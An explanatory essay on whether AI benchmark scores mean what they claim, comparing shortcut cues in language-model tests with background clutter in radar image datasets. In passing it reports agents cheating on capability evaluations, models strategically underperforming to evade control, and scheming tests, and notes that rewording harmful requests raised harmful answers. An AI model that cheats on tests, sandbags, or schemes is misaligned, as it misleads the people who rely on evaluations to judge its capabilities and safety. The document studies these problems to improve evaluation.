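Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 four-option questions correctly. In a second run, it sees only the options and gets 90 right. If it gets x questions right in both runs, it gets 160 − x right only when it can see the question.

At most, x is 90. It is also at least 50, because 160 + 90 = 250 correct answers have to fit into 200 questions, so at least 50 questions must hold two. Therefore

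160 − 90 = 70 ≤ correct only with the question ≤ 160 − 50 = 110

An evaluator who has kept the results for each question can simply count.

Guessing would give 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. A score of 90 is more than six standard deviations above that average, and guessing would produce a score that high about once in a billion attempts. So this model can extract information about the answers from the options.

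The AI model may not have had a reliable cue for all 90 questions it answered correctly. Under the simple guessing model, it identified about 53 of the answers from the options and guessed the other 37. For some of the 53, it may have reconstructed the question from the options and then answered from knowledge of the subject.

The result also doesn't show how the model got 160 questions right. It may have known the answers to all of the 90 and ignored the cues once it could read the question. The 70 to 110 aren't proof of knowledge either. If x is 90, the model got 70 of the remaining 110 right, and about 13 of those would be lucky guesses. It could also have memorised others from a leaked copy of the test. To find out what the model relies on, the evaluator has to change the options and see whether the answers change.

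### Training a simple model on the test set

A model may fail without the image only because it never had a chance to learn the benchmark's regularities. Radar controls avoid this problem because the network trains on the benchmark's own backgrounds. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a similar approach for benchmarks that have no training set.

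The designer divides the questions at random into five parts, trains a small language model on the text and answers of four parts, and scores it on the fifth, never giving it the images. After five rounds, the model has been scored on every question without having trained on it. The gain over the model's score before training measures how much a system can learn from the question set alone.

Brown and colleagues did this with Qwen2-7B. The model's score is the average probability it gave to the correct option or, for numerical questions, how close its answer was to the correct one. They calculated the gains from unrounded scores.

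| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (visual judgments such as depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions selected to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (knowledge-heavy questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

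With the images hidden, scores on MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions were similar, at 24.2 and 25.5. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, a difference that hiding the images alone would not have revealed. Some of the patterns are simple. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2, and in CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

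Even developers who never train a model on test answers do train on similar questions, and those can carry the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's own templates, covering most of its question types. The model's VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so nearly all of what looked like progress in spatial understanding was possible without seeing the video.

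The method found almost no learnable pattern in MMMU, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, probably from general knowledge. A designer therefore also needs to run the ordinary test without images. A small gain is only a lower bound, since a stronger model might learn more. Dividing the questions randomly can also put questions about the same scene in both the training and test sets, as happens with near-duplicate chips in radar. Keeping all questions about a scene in the same set reduced the VSI-Bench gain only slightly, to 17.0 points.

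Repairing the benchmark is harder than diagnosing it. The diagnosis takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for 5,130 questions. For the repair, Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to delete 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The trained video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the remaining questions form a somewhat different test.

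### Changing the cue

To learn whether a system uses a cue when all the other information is available, researchers have to change only the cue. Making the grass slightly darker or brighter lowered radar networks' scores by 24 to 73 points. Swapping the letters at the edge of two X-rays shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19 by factors of hundreds or more. Disguising familiar code lowered the share of issues that models solved by 6 to 14 points, so they depended on their cue much less than the radar networks did.

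Experiments can rarely change only one thing, so the more convincing ones also tested a similar change that should have made little difference. Anthropic suppressed random features as well as those related to testing. The chest X-ray study swapped in images with the same correct answer as well as images with the opposite answer. The coding study also disguised issues that were too new for the models to have seen. The rewording of AdvBench had no such comparison, so the size of its effect is less certain than it appears in the table.

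The other limit is that someone has to suspect the cue first. Nobody would vary the brightness of a field without a reason to think brightness mattered.

### Collecting new test data

Testing a model on new data can expose its reliance on cues that nobody has thought of. A network that scored 96.8% on vehicles in familiar scenes scored 22.8% in unfamiliar ones, and COVID-19 detectors lost half their predictive performance at hospitals in another country. But the drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause. In the radar case, most of the drop remained after Shaya cropped the images to the vehicle.

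Testing a model on new data won't expose its reliance on cues that the old data shares, as a patient's sex might be in X-rays from a second hospital. Splitting a new dataset at random can also put the same scenes in both the training and test sets, as it did with ATRNet-STAR's five scenes, so the test doesn't measure how well the model handles unfamiliar ones.

New questions can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of an older general-knowledge test, with extra wrong options written by a language model. Balepur and colleagues found that these options lowered accuracy, as intended, but that some were implausible and some questions had more than one right answer. Some of the added difficulty therefore came from errors in the questions.

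### Attribution, transcripts and real outcomes

Heat maps and Shapley values are most useful for deciding what to test next. In the COVID-19 study, heat maps highlighted the lettering, and altering it then confirmed that the model relied on it. Estimates of how much each feature contributes depend on the method. For the same radar network design, two studies estimated clutter's contribution at 24% and 36%.

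A frontier model's own explanation may seem to offer a similar kind of attribution, but models have described medical images that nobody gave them.

Transcripts of agents' actions are better evidence because they record what the agent did, but their volume makes them hard to review. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. If 0.3% of runs succeed by cheating, as on Cybench, a reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has a 26% chance of finding at least one such run (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance requires reading about 1,000 transcripts. This is why CAISI has language models read them first.

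The review also found faults in CAISI's own instructions. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the source code reasonable. It had also not told them that they must use the specified flaw. The new rules allow the download and require agents to use that flaw, which reduced false alarms in the transcript review. Reviewers can still see only what the transcript records, such as a search for a walkthrough, so they may mistake an agent that remembers the walkthrough from training for an expert.

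Comparing test results with real outcomes comes closest to answering the question decision-makers have. The laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from models that outscored experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's comparison with real ChatGPT conversations found one kind of misbehaviour to be about 20 times as common as predicted. Neither result shows which feature of the earlier test was at fault. Real outcomes also take time to observe, and the worst harms need to be caught before they happen.

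### Construct validity

Construct validity is in doubt here. Psychologists have long used this term for how well a test score supports claims about the thing it stands for, such as intelligence or, in a language model, reasoning or harmlessness. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

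Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Although 78.2% defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

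Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including defining the ability being tested, controlling for unrelated skills, checking for contamination and analysing errors. They don't explicitly recommend withholding part of the input, though controlling for unrelated skills comes close. Analysing errors is a poor substitute because shortcuts produce correct answers. A network with 99.1% accuracy on MSTAR makes about 29 mistakes on 3,203 test images, and studying them all might not reveal that the ground alone was enough to identify most of the other vehicles.

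Another check compares results across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models, which is called convergent validity. Two of the benchmarks did badly by this standard. The correlation between networks' rankings on ATRNet-STAR's random split and on its new scenes was about 0.1, and the correlation between models' rankings on the original and reworded HarmBench was about −0.1.

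Agreement between tests is less informative because the tests may share a cue. Models rarely gave harmful answers on AdvBench, HarmBench or StrongREJECT until Golchin and Wetter reworded the requests.

### Where the comparison with radar fails

A radar classifier trains on the benchmark's own data, so it learns whatever is peculiar about the benchmark. Frontier models mostly learn their shortcuts from the many exams and quizzes in their training text, or from leaked copies of the test. A radar classifier that has memorised the meadow in its training images fails on images from another field, but a language model that can spot the best-written option can do so on any multiple-choice test, so new questions from similar writers may not expose the shortcut.

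As a control, radar researchers can retrain a network on masked images so that it adapts to them. Outside evaluators usually can't retrain a frontier model, so when they leave out an image, the results reflect the model's reaction to a strange request as well as its knowledge. In such tests, GPT-4o often refused to answer, and GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess. The radar remedies also relied on retraining, so an outside evaluator who finds a shortcut in a frontier model can usually fix only the test.

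The background can be cut out of an image, but most tasks have no separate background to remove. In a hacking test, the surroundings are part of the problem, and finding something the organisers left unguarded is a hacking skill. In the UK institute's sabotage tests, the task itself made models suspicious, so the cause of the suspicion could not have been removed while keeping the test.

Frontier models can also search for cues, such as labels stored in the file system. A radar network can't, because it only applies the same calculation to every image chip. A more speculative worry is that models might conceal what they know. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, notes that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted. If a model did this unprompted on WMDP, it could score low both with and without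 the questions. An options-only control would then wrongly suggest that the test has no shortcuts and that the model lacks the knowledge.

Evidence that a model can underperform when instructed does not show that it is inclined to, and claims about hidden motives need controls too. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken* describes an AISI report on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes. The report found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

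The errors also have different consequences: false confidence in a radar sensor, a false alarm about a dangerous capability, or false assurance about safety. A developer should consider these consequences when deciding what to do while a score is in doubt. If a model scores high on hazardous knowledge, the developer can keep extra safeguards in place and run a repaired test, with some inconvenience. Doubt about a high safety score, however, undermines the main argument for release.

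### Why MSTAR stayed in use

Radar researchers have known about MSTAR's background problem since 2004, yet more than half of the studies in the field still rely on the dataset. Liu and colleagues document several reasons. Radar images of vehicles are expensive to collect, sensitive and hard to label. MSTAR was also unusually varied for its time, and researchers could compare their work with a long record of published results on it. Liu and colleagues' own dataset, ATRNet-STAR, took nearly two years and considerable resources to build.

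The listed alternatives to MSTAR were not good replacements. Public access to the QinetiQ images is unconfirmed. Gotcha, a set of civilian vehicles, comes as raw radar echoes that users must turn into images. A laboratory set covers only scale models of two vehicle types. SAMPLE's simulated images are public, but the measured images paired with them come from MSTAR.

All this explains why nobody replaced the data for so long, but not why so few papers reported a background-only score next to the usual one, even though doing so needs no new flights and little computing. The reasons can only be guessed at. Researchers may have had little reason to run a control that could make a 99% result look worse. Many machine-learning researchers also wouldn't have seen the first warnings, which appeared at a NATO symposium and a radar conference. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because later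 papers described the flaw and used MSTAR anyway.

Ground clutter appears to help some methods more than others, so comparisons between them may be unfair. Across eight networks, the clutter's share of the score ranged from 27% to 50%, and the network with the largest share also had the highest accuracy.

A full repair of MSTAR may no longer be possible because, as Shaya points out, the collection details that might explain the link between vehicle and ground are not public.

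### Whether evaluators publish such checks

Some researchers and developers now publish checks on their evaluations. O'Brien and colleagues reported separate scores for the WMDP questions that models could answer from the answer options alone. METR published three time horizons for one model, each with a different rule for counting cheating. Anthropic and OpenAI have released experiments on whether their own safety tests are representative. AISI wrote that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

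These are individual decisions by organisations that were looking for problems. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control. In 2026 Shaya was still recommending that radar papers report background-only and target-only scores, which suggests that this isn't yet standard practice. Bean and colleagues' sample ends in 2024, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

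NIST (2025) has encouraged other evaluators to look for cheating in their transcripts and share what they find. Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders check them too. The SWE-bench project, for example, hosts logs of the runs behind its leaderboard. When someone discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's version history, other people went back through the logs to see how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI also learned from those logs that other evaluators ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preference.
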